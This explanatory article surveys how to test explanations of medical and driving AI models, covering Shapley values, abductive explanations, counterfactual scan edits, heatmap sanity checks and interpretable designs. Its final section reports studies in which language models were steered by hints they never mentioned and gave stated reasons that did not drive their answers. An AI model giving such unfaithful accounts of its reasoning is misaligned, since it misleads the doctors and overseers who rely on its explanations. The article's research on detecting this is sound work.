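An input feature is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output while everything else stays the same. It is sufficient if keeping it fixed keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature can be either one without being the other, but people often conflate the two when they say that a model "used" something.

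Suppose a car stops if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and both are present. If an engineer removes the red light from the input, the car still stops for the pedestrian, and if the engineer removes only the pedestrian, it still stops for the light. Each therefore scores 0 for necessity, although either one alone would have been sufficient to stop the car. An engineer who ran only these two tests might wrongly conclude that the car had ignored both.

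The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players, gives a different answer. It adds the features in every possible order, records how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and takes the average. Write 1 for "stops" and 0 for "drives on". If the red light comes first, it changes the output from 0 to 1. If it comes second, the car has already stopped and the light adds nothing:

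Shapley value of the red light = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The pedestrian also gets ½, by the same calculation. But ½ does not reveal how the two reasons combine. Compare a car that brakes only when its camera and its radar both report an obstacle, as both do here:

| Score for each feature | Red light *or* pedestrian | Camera *and* radar |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0 |
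| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

A falsely detected pedestrian could stop the first car on an empty road, but a false radar signal alone could not make the second car brake. An engineer could not tell these designs apart from the Shapley values alone.

The same thing happens with scans. Suppose another patient has a pale patch in each lung, and either patch would justify a diagnosis of pneumonia. The software flags any score above 0.60, and a technician produces these results:

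| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Both patches present | 0.87 |
| Left patch removed | 0.84 |
| Right patch removed | 0.83 |
| Both removed | 0.12 |

Removing either patch alone lowers the score by only 0.03 or 0.04, but removing both lowers it by 0.75. The Shapley values are 0.37 for the left patch and 0.38 for the right. An auditor who removed one patch at a time might conclude that the lungs barely affected the score and start searching for a nonexistent shortcut.

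Removing one reason at a time therefore understates the role of reasons that back each other up. The same applies to blanking out one area of a heatmap or deleting one sentence from a chain of thought. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses the term "contrastive reason" for a set of features whose change can flip the output. For the car at the red light, the smallest such set has two features, so testing one feature at a time can't find it. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and over a million combinations, so an auditor usually has to choose likely groups, such as all the abnormal areas in the lungs.

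*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) looks for sets of inputs that do well on both tests. The red light and the pedestrian would qualify as a set, because together they guarantee that the car stops, and removing both lets it drive on.

Shapley values can also credit features that contribute little or nothing. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which one quantity influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the first adds no information, but it still gets a positive Shapley value because it is informative in orders where it comes before the others. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there are rules under which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. The proof constructs these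 rules deliberately, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in medical or driving models, but it does mean that a high Shapley value alone can't prove that a feature mattered.

### Explanations with a guarantee

"Irrelevant" has an exact meaning in that proof, based on abductive explanations. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features that guarantees the same decision, so any other patient with the same values for those features would get the same output from the model. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such explanation and irrelevant if it appears in none. The decision at the crossing has two explanations, {red light} and {pedestrian}, so both features are relevant even though neither is necessary.

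*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes how software can find an explanation. The software starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, then frees them one at a time. After freeing each one, it checks whether any values of the free features could change the output. If so, it fixes that feature again. The features still fixed at the end form the explanation.

The result can depend on the order in which the software frees the inputs. If it frees the red light first, it ends with {pedestrian}, and a report containing only that explanation would omit the light. The guarantee would still be correct, but an investigator might wrongly conclude that the car would have driven through the red light if the crossing had been clear. An investigator should ask for all the explanations, or at least run the search in several orders.

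A decision can also have several minimal explanations of different sizes. If a model flags a patient who has finding A, or who has both B and C, then a patient with all three has two minimal explanations, {A} and {B, C}. *FAME* (2026) uses "minimum" only for the smallest, here {A}. The guarantee in *FAME* covers only a fixed range of changes around the original input. For an X-ray, it might hold when each free pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, but not cover the removal of a whole patch.

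Checking every possible value also takes far more computation than running the model a few hundred times. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the network with a smaller one that merges similar units and gives a range sure to contain the original output. If the whole range leads to the same decision, the guarantee carries over to the original network. Sonna and Grastien worked with 8 to 13 yes-or-no features per patient. A 1,024 by 1,024 X-ray has over a million pixels, so for now abductive explanations seem more practical for models that use a short table of symptoms and test results.

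### Edits that resemble real scans

Removing a feature from a table is simple, but every pixel in an image must have some value. If a technician covers a pale patch on a chest X-ray with a black rectangle, the model receives an image unlike any in its training data. A lower score might mean that the patch mattered, or that the model reacted to the rectangle itself. A realistic edit would replace the patch with healthy lung as it would look in that patient.

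Generative models can now make such edits. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, used one to test whether a classifier was detecting chest drains instead of pneumothoraces. They marked the pneumothorax as the area to replace and the drain as an area the model had to leave unchanged. The model could also adjust the surroundings to avoid a visible border. This produced 628 usable images with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set.

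One classifier was trained on images in which drains and pneumothoraces nearly always appeared together. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% on the real test set to 17.9% on the edited images, and it still reported a pneumothorax in about four out of five images that no longer had one. To check whether the edits had caused the errors, Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier, which they had also trained to outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%. The edits therefore can't explain most of the first classifier's drop, though flaws in the edited images may account for some of the second classifier's 12-point drop.

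This is better evidence about a single image than a difference in accuracy between patient groups. If the output stays positive after the tester edits out the pneumothorax, the pneumothorax was not necessary for it. To find out whether the drain was necessary, the tester also has to remove the drain and keep the pneumothorax. If the output stays positive both times, either finding may be enough on its own, as with the red light and the pedestrian.

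Generative models also learn shortcuts, so an editor trained on images where drains and pneumothoraces appear together may remove both when asked to remove one. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows that several earlier editors, when asked to add fluid to the lungs, also changed the age and race that software predicted from the image. If a diagnostic model uses age as a shortcut, like the one Jabbour and colleagues studied, an edit that made the patient look older could raise the model's score even if it ignored the fluid. The paper proposes restricting changes to a chosen region.

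Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, count an edit as valid only if the image is usable, the requested change is present, nothing else has changed and there are no visible flaws. Of 2,400 edits, 93.5% passed. Two readers checked 240 requests without knowing which method had produced each image, and the rate was 93.3% after they settled their disagreements. However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and an editing model may do worse on scans from another hospital. Even at this rate, about one edit in 15 is invalid, so an investigator examining one patient's scan should make several edits and have a radiologist check each one.

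Editing a scan may leave traces that a classifier might respond to but a radiologist cannot see. A useful control is to have the editor redraw the same area without removing anything. Suppose this alone lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.80, while removing the patch lowers it to 0.30. Redrawing may then account for 0.07 of the fall, and the patch for most of the rest. Afaq and Raza also stress that their edits do not predict how a patient's body would respond to a change. A scan with the fluid edited out can show how the model would score such an image, but not how the patient's scan would look after treatment.

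### Traffic after the car leaves its recorded path

Changing a driving scene raises an additional problem, because other road users would have responded to what the car did. In the simplest simulators, such as one that *DriveMLP* (2026) describes, they follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. This is adequate for finding out why the software started braking, since nothing has diverged from the recording up to that moment, but much less useful for finding out whether gentler braking would have prevented a crash.

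In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in 2,636 scenes chosen because other drivers would need to react. When the car left its recorded path and the other traffic kept to its own, the car was in a collision in 83% of the scenes. Models that simulate reacting drivers did much better. With the best model, the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the car through their own fault fell from 0.98 to 0.14, still about one for every seven scenes. The models that matched recorded traffic most closely were not always the best at reacting, so a simulator's realism on ordinary recordings is weak evidence that its altered scenes are right.

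Simulated traffic that reacts to the car also makes a result harder to interpret. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses it for training but returns to recorded traffic for testing, because errors in the simulated drivers would otherwise affect the car's score. In *RECAST* (2026), the same driving software got different results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles, so an error caused by a badly drawn van could be mistaken for a fault in the car's planning.

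Newer generative models produce video of the whole scene. *ReactDrive* (2026) checks its videos against recorded movements when the car's path is unchanged. When the path changes, no recording exists for comparison, so it measures how closely the car follows the requested path, how many frames suggest a collision, and which videos people prefer. Fewer collisions do not necessarily make a video more accurate, because the simulated drivers may avoid the car more skilfully than real ones would, making a dangerous manoeuvre look safe.

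For the invented crash, an investigator can calculate how much the outcome of gentler braking depends on the van driver's reaction time. The van hit the car 1.4 seconds after the car started braking. If both vehicles were travelling at 40 km/h and the car slowed at 7 metres per second squared, this fits an initial gap of about 7 metres and a van driver who had not yet braked. If the car had slowed at only 2 metres per second squared and the van could brake at 6, a driver who reacted after 2 seconds would have missed the car by about a metre, but one who reacted after 2.5 seconds would have hit it. The recording shows only that the driver took at least 1.4 seconds to react, so either outcome is possible.

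## Checking whether a heatmap shows what an image model used

Few doctors have the time and access to edit a scan and rerun the model. Software can produce a heatmap almost as quickly as it scores the image, so heatmaps are a common way to explain a result. For the invented X-ray that scored 0.87 for pneumonia, the heatmap might highlight the pale patch in the lower lung. What a doctor can infer about the model from that highlight depends on how the software calculated the colours.

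### How the software calculates the colours

The simplest heatmap shows gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a model that has only two inputs:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradients are the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Suppose these are 3 and 0.5, the first pixel is black (0) and the second is white (1). The heatmap shows the first pixel as six times as important, although the whole score came from the second. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. It can also miss a pixel that matters. If either of two patches is enough to push the score to its maximum, slightly changing one of them has no effect, so both look dark on the map.

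Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, gives smoother maps. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a set of grids called feature maps, and each grid shows how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every feature map *A*ᵏ a weight, which is the average gradient of the score *y* over the grid's *Z* cells. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

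αₖ = (1/*Z*) × sum over cells of ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ

heatmap = max(0, sum over *k* of αₖ*A*ᵏ)

Here is an example with four cells and two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25:

| Part of the image | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Weighted total | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap highlights only the upper left. The lower left looks as empty as the lower right because its evidence for the diagnosis (+1) and against it (−1) cancelled out. The upper right also looks empty, although it lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other categories, but an auditor who wants to know why a model missed a tumour would need to see them.

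Some networks average each feature map and add up the averages with fixed weights. For these networks, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the totals sum to the score minus a constant before the negative ones are dropped. In the example, 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.5. Because the heatmap is the score spread out over the image, it cannot be used as an independent check on whether the score is right.

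The grid is also coarse. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network turns an image 320 pixels wide into a 10-by-10 grid. If the X-ray covers 40 centimetres, each cell is 4 centimetres across, larger than many lung tumours. The software enlarges and smooths the grid for display, which makes it look more precise than it is.

A bright region on a Grad-CAM map means that patterns that raise the score being explained were active in or near that region. The map doesn't identify those patterns, show that disease is present, or establish that the score would fall without them. Software often scales the colours to each map's own maximum, so an image that scores 0.05 can look as red as one that scores 0.95.

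The patient in the invented case had heart failure, which can leave fluid in the lungs that shows up as a pale patch. The heatmap would highlight that patch whether the model had picked up signs of infection or had mistaken fluid for infection. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) makes the same point with a photograph of a husky. The heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much like the one for "transverse flute".

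### Randomising the model's weights

If a heatmap reflects what a model learned in training, erasing that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed the same, and so did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. The maps that stayed the same seem convincing because they redraw the object in the picture, much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

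Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing useful about digits. Some other methods were harder to judge by eye. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Its heatmap still showed the shape of a bird after several layers had been made random, even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original heatmap.

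Results on medical images have been less consistent. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the test with eight methods on chest X-rays. Five failed on images of pneumothorax and two on images of pneumonia. Guided Backprop passed on both, while XRAI, the best at locating disease, failed on both.

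The criterion for passing may explain part of the difference. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomising the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. A method's results on other models and tasks are a poor guide, so an auditor should run the test on the model and type of scan in question.

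Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the model. Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layer of two chest X-ray networks in 2026, and the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.030 for one network and −0.125 for the other. Both networks' maps passed easily, but they were almost no help in finding wrong diagnoses.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

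To test whether the highlighted pixels mattered, software can delete those that are brightest in the heatmap, rerun the model and measure how far the score falls. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 studies, recommends doing this in 5 to 10 steps and measuring the area under the resulting curve. An insertion test adds pixels back, brightest first.

The test needs a control. Suppose deleting the tenth of the invented X-ray that the heatmap marks brightest lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.45. If deleting a random tenth lowers it to 0.50, most of the fall comes from damaging the image, and the heatmap shows very little about what the model used.

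Grad-CAM has done badly against this control. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the highlighted pixels of chest X-rays and measured the model's score as the share of pixels grew. The area under the curve was 0.594 for Grad-CAM, 0.683 for randomly chosen pixels and 0.735 for the best method, a version of integrated gradients. The study advises caution with this measure because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused and did better on a related measure. The focused look is a weak reason to doubt the numbers, since it is only evidence that the maps are plausible. A better reason is that random pixels scattered across the chest may preserve a rough version of the whole picture, while keeping only a single Grad-CAM region hides everything else. As with black rectangles, the model is also scoring images unlike those it was trained on, a problem that realistic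 edits partly avoid.

### Comparing the map with radiologists' outlines

Many studies compare heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists. The hit rate is the share of findings for which the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline. Chapagai and colleagues measured hit rates on 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Grad-CAM scored 57.5% on their convolutional network and 38.1% on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Radiologists who marked a single point scored 88.8%. Hit rates varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's rate was 96.4% for an enlarged heart on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining on images from Hanoi.

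The figure for the heart is less impressive than it looks because the heart is always in roughly the same place. To test for this, Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around each heatmap's bright region and compared it with boxes of the same size in other positions, such as the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box met the standard every time. Grad-CAM and a similar method clearly beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure of overlap. The test is not impossibly hard, since radiologists passed the same kind of test on four to seven of the seven or eight findings in another collection.

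Arun and colleagues had used a similar control, a single average of all the outlines in their training and validation images. This average matched or beat most of the heatmap methods at locating a pneumothorax. A network trained on the outlines did much better than any heatmap, and Arun and colleagues recommend such a network for locating disease.

*DD-CAM* (2026) uses delta debugging to find a minimal set of feature maps that preserves the model's decision. This raised the heatmap's overlap with radiologists' boxes to 0.263, 4.4 times Grad-CAM's, where overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the heatmap and boxes cover together. Its precision was 0.307, so roughly 70% of the area it highlighted was outside the boxes.

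But agreement with a radiologist tests whether a heatmap is plausible, not whether it is faithful to what the model used. If a model detects pneumothorax from the chest drain, a faithful heatmap should highlight the drain and miss the radiologist's outline. A miss can therefore mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the model used something else, and there is no way to distinguish the two from the comparison alone. In Qiu, the two standards gave different results for a new method, which multiplies an ordinary heatmap by a map of how unusual each part of the X-ray is compared with other patients' X-rays. The new method beat the moved boxes on more findings than the older methods did, but its maps were the least faithful of the three kinds when Qiu covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the score.

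Chapagai and colleagues tested whether an odd-looking heatmap warns of a wrong diagnosis, using 303,768 decisions per model from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest instead of the background, and checked whether this separated correct positive findings from false ones. For the convolutional network at its training hospital, the AUROC was 0.484, about the same as guessing. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold, reached 0.646. Adding the heatmap measure to a detector based on confidence never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011.

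In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with heatmaps most concentrated on the chest lowered it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap slightly raised the rate. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might do better by looking at exactly which part of the lung is bright, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test readers. Their result rules out the simplest use of heatmaps as an automatic alarm, because the maps for false findings were usually as well placed as those for correct ones.

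### Adding slight noise

A heatmap should stay roughly the same when a tiny change to the image doesn't affect the model's output, and it should change when the output does. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely seven methods met these two conditions on subtly altered chest X-rays. The best correlations were 0.12 for staying the same and 0.25 for changing, where 1 is perfect. In a commercial company's research prototype, the alterations lowered the AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the heatmap, so a doctor looking at the heatmap would not have seen that the diagnoses were worse. Two radiologists shown pairs of images correctly identified the altered ones less than 44.8% of the time.

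Other results look much better. The meta-analysis *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* reports a stability of 0.89 with 10% noise for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, in radiology, and 0.82 for Grad-CAM on tissue slides. But the studies it combines differ widely, and ordinary noise is a milder test than changes chosen to alter the map or the output but not both. High stability can also be a bad sign, since a method that only traces the edges in an image would produce very stable maps.

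A stricter check is to retrain the model and see whether the heatmaps stay the same. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice and compared the heatmaps. On pneumothorax images, the similarity ranged from 0.176 to 0.643 depending on the heatmap method, where 1 means identical, while two networks trained to outline the disease reached 0.976. Some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the heatmap methods, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different cues. No method met all four of the study's criteria: heatmaps had to locate the disease, change when the network's weights were randomised, agree between retrained networks, and agree between networks of different designs. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) reached the same result for AI diagnoses of bones and joints in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*.

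### What audits of image models have found

Audits have found many models relying on shortcuts, and heatmaps would have exposed only some of them. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia models on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of one system's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the other's. Their networks could tell the two systems' images apart almost perfectly, and ranking patients' pneumonia risk by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A pneumonia model trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 on images from a third system.

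A heatmap can reveal a hospital-specific cue that appears in one place, such as a metal marker in the corner. But hospitals process images differently, which affects contrast throughout the image. The heatmap would be bright over the lungs whether the model was responding to contrast there or detecting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues exposed the problem by comparing hospitals.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit by DeGrave and colleagues of models that detected COVID-19 on X-rays. The auditors used heatmaps and generative models, which transformed images to show what distinguished a COVID-19 diagnosis from the alternative. Some of the detectors relied on the letter that marks the patient's right or left side, and on how the patient was positioned. A heatmap can show the letter clearly, but a highlighted shoulder is much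 harder to interpret, because the model may have responded to the shoulder's angle, the density of the bone or the dark edge beside it.

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) relied more heavily on generated images. It examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions. Software altered each photograph until the classifier changed its answer, and dermatologists described what was different. The differences included features that dermatologists use themselves, such as the lesion's pigment pattern, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

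Colour balance affects every pixel, so no heatmap could have marked it as a cause. The map might have highlighted the lesion, where a dermatologist would expect the evidence to be. Heatmaps have the same problem with the models that used a patient's age as a shortcut, because signs of age are spread across the bones, heart and lungs. Generated images show what changed as well as where, but dermatologists can describe only the differences they can see.

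### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin argues against trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions, because users can't tell when a simplified explanation is wrong. Rudin wants developers to instead build models whose calculations people can follow.

A concept bottleneck model does this by scoring named medical features first and calculating the diagnosis only from those scores. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a review that recommends such designs, gives examples including spiculation (spikes around the edge of a tumour) and necrosis (dead tissue). Suppose a model scores spiculation at 0.9 and necrosis at 0.2, and weights them 0.7 and 0.3:

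risk = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

A radiologist who sees a smooth edge can change the spiculation score from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers the risk to 0.13. An investigator can also see immediately that the spiculation score was the mistake.

Prototype models compare parts of a scan with stored examples, so the explanation for a prediction is that an area resembles a patch from an earlier patient's scan. Other designs limit which parts of the image the model can combine. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that processes each patch separately, so a patch's contribution can't depend on the rest of the image, as it can in an ordinary network.

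Interpretable designs used to reduce accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues compared a standard network for photographs with a version modified to produce an earlier kind of heatmap. The modified version had an error rate of 33.4%, compared with 30.4% for the standard one. The loss of accuracy now seems small or absent for some tasks. Qiu cites a prototype model with an average AUROC of 0.828 on a standard chest X-ray test, compared with 0.805 to 0.807 for an ordinary network of the type it builds on. Other differences in training may explain the gain, but the result is evidence against a large, unavoidable loss of accuracy. Abgrall and colleagues also report that the difference in accuracy is often minimal for structured medical data, such as tables of test results.

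The harder problem is whether the names are accurate. A network still calculates the spiculation score from pixels, and it may use the wrong ones. If the developer trains the concepts and the diagnosis together, the scores can also carry hidden information. A spiculation score of 0.71 could come to mean "spiky, from the cancer centre" and 0.74 "spiky, from the general hospital", and the final step could use the difference. The displayed formula would still be exactly the one the model used, but "spiculation" would no longer accurately describe the number.

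In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found signs that the pixels behind a concept score often did not correspond to the named concept. They relied on heatmap methods, so their evidence shares those methods' weaknesses. A stronger test would be to edit the spikes out of a scan and check whether the spiculation score falls while the other scores stay the same.

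Prototypes have a similar problem, because a network may measure similarity differently from a doctor. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that ordinary image compression could change which patches a prototype network matched. The model that Qiu cites also chooses its prototypes using labels that software extracted from radiology reports, and a review found such labels considerably less accurate than their documentation stated. A patch stored as an example of pneumonia may therefore show no pneumonia. To mark the location of disease, the model also relies on a class activation map, the earlier kind of heatmap that Grad-CAM generalises.

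These designs still give an investigator more to work with than a heatmap does, because each named score is a specific claim that someone can test, though the testing remains necessary.

### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient. They would put the effort into validation, meaning thorough tests of the model's accuracy on many patients and in different hospitals. Medicine already accepts treatments on this basis. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works.

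When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from its training hospital to Stanford with the same thresholds, the share of cases of fluid in the lungs that it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or about one of the 121 cases at Stanford. The network still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the hospital could have recovered much of the loss by resetting the threshold on a local sample. A heatmap would not have revealed the problem. Heatmaps may not make doctors more accurate either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heatmaps added almost nothing to the AI's prediction.

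Defenders of explanation reply that validation can also miss a shortcut if it works in every hospital tested. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. More tests at the same hospital would probably have confirmed that the shortcut worked, because priests visit dying patients. Only someone who examined the model's inputs would realise that the predictions could fail if visiting habits changed. Explanations therefore help developers decide what to validate. This is a strong argument for using explanations to audit a whole model, but it gives a doctor little reason to trust the heatmap for one patient.

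In *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt argues that validation should come first and interpretable design second, and that after-the-fact explanations should be used only to audit whole models, never to explain an individual prediction to a patient. That seems sensible for the clinic, but an incident investigator has to explain an individual prediction, and high accuracy across 10,000 patients doesn't explain why one patient's X-ray scored 0.87. The investigator can use the heatmap to choose which areas of the image to edit first, and should also test causes that a heatmap can't show, such as contrast or the patient's apparent age.

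## Checking the reasons a medical language model gives

A language model gives its reasons in sentences, which are easier to test than a coloured patch. Suppose a doctor also describes the invented pneumonia patient to a language model. The description includes shortness of breath, a cough, a temperature of 38.1°C, swollen ankles, the pale patch on the X-ray, and a referral letter with the words "probable pneumonia". The model answers "pneumonia" and cites the cough, the temperature and the patch. These reasons are sensible, but the answer may have depended on the letter, which the model doesn't mention.

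### Three tests

The first test is ablation, or removing one part of the input to see whether the output changes. An auditor deletes the temperature from the case and runs the model again. If the output changes to "heart failure", the temperature was necessary for the original diagnosis.

A hint test checks whether a model's explanation includes a cause that the experimenter controls. The experimenter asks the same question with and without an added line such as "the correct answer is B". If the model chooses B only when the line is there, a faithful explanation would mention the line. The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They steered models' answers with features that the models never mentioned in their explanations, according to *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim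 and Teo, 2026).

In the third test, the experimenter rewords the case but keeps every fact. If the answer changes, the wording had an effect that the explanation's medical reasons can't account for.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning instead of the case. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably did not rely on that step. But these tests require the full chain of thought, which the leading commercial providers withhold.

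### Removing the stated reasons

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran ablation and hint tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the ablation test, each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then used software to replace one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and ask the model again. Replacing a quotation changed the answer only 10% to 12% of the time.

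This is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it seems. In the paper's sample case, a baby has silver hair, unusual white blood cells and repeated infections. The software redacts the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions that the baby has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The model could therefore have relied heavily on the infections and still given the same answer. Even a complete redaction would miss reasons that can substitute for each other, like the two pale patches in the earlier example.

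Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and they take this as a sign that the models made up their reasons afterwards. But the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT originally got 8 of the 100 answers wrong and 92 right. Removals corrected a wrong answer 31% of the time and spoiled a right one 5% of the time, so one removal per question would, on average, spoil between four and five answers and correct two or three. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, as expected if at least some of the removed facts mattered.

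Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models, mostly small or freely downloadable, on 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and software removed them from the question one at a time. The score for a question *q* is

score = (number of cited concepts *c* for which *A*(*q* without *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)) / (number of cited concepts)

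where *A* is the model's answer. The average was 0.233, so removing a cited concept changed the answer less than a quarter of the time.

Their worked case is a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, whose mother took lithium and had an alcohol problem. GPT-4o-mini predicts a low level of parathyroid hormone and cites five concepts:

| Cited concept | In the case as printed? | Answer after removal |
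|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes (jaw and palate) | Unchanged |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes (single vessel) | Changed |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Only as an answer option, "Low PTH" | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the case. The paper does not explain what the software removed to test it. If the software removed nothing, the answer changed by chance. If it removed the findings that suggest the syndrome, it tested those findings a second time. To remove hypoparathyroidism, the software may have deleted the chosen answer from the list, which would force a change. If we count only the three concepts that appear in the patient's details, the score is 1/3.

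Chance matters because a language model can change its answer when nobody has removed anything. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how consistently each model answered, but they report no reruns of the unchanged question as a control for the ablation test. Their consistency figures still allow a rough check. If a model gives its usual answer in a share *p* of runs, two runs will disagree with a probability between 1 − *p* and 2(1 − *p*). If the ablation runs were as random as the repeated ones, the comparison looks like this:

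| Model | Usual answer, share of runs | Changes expected from rerunning alone | Changes after removing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.96 | 4–8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 8–16% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 8–16% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 0.91 | 9–18% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.83 | 17–34% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.73 | 27–54% | 28% |

Removing a concept had a real effect for the first three models, but for the other three, rerunning the question unchanged might have produced as many changes.

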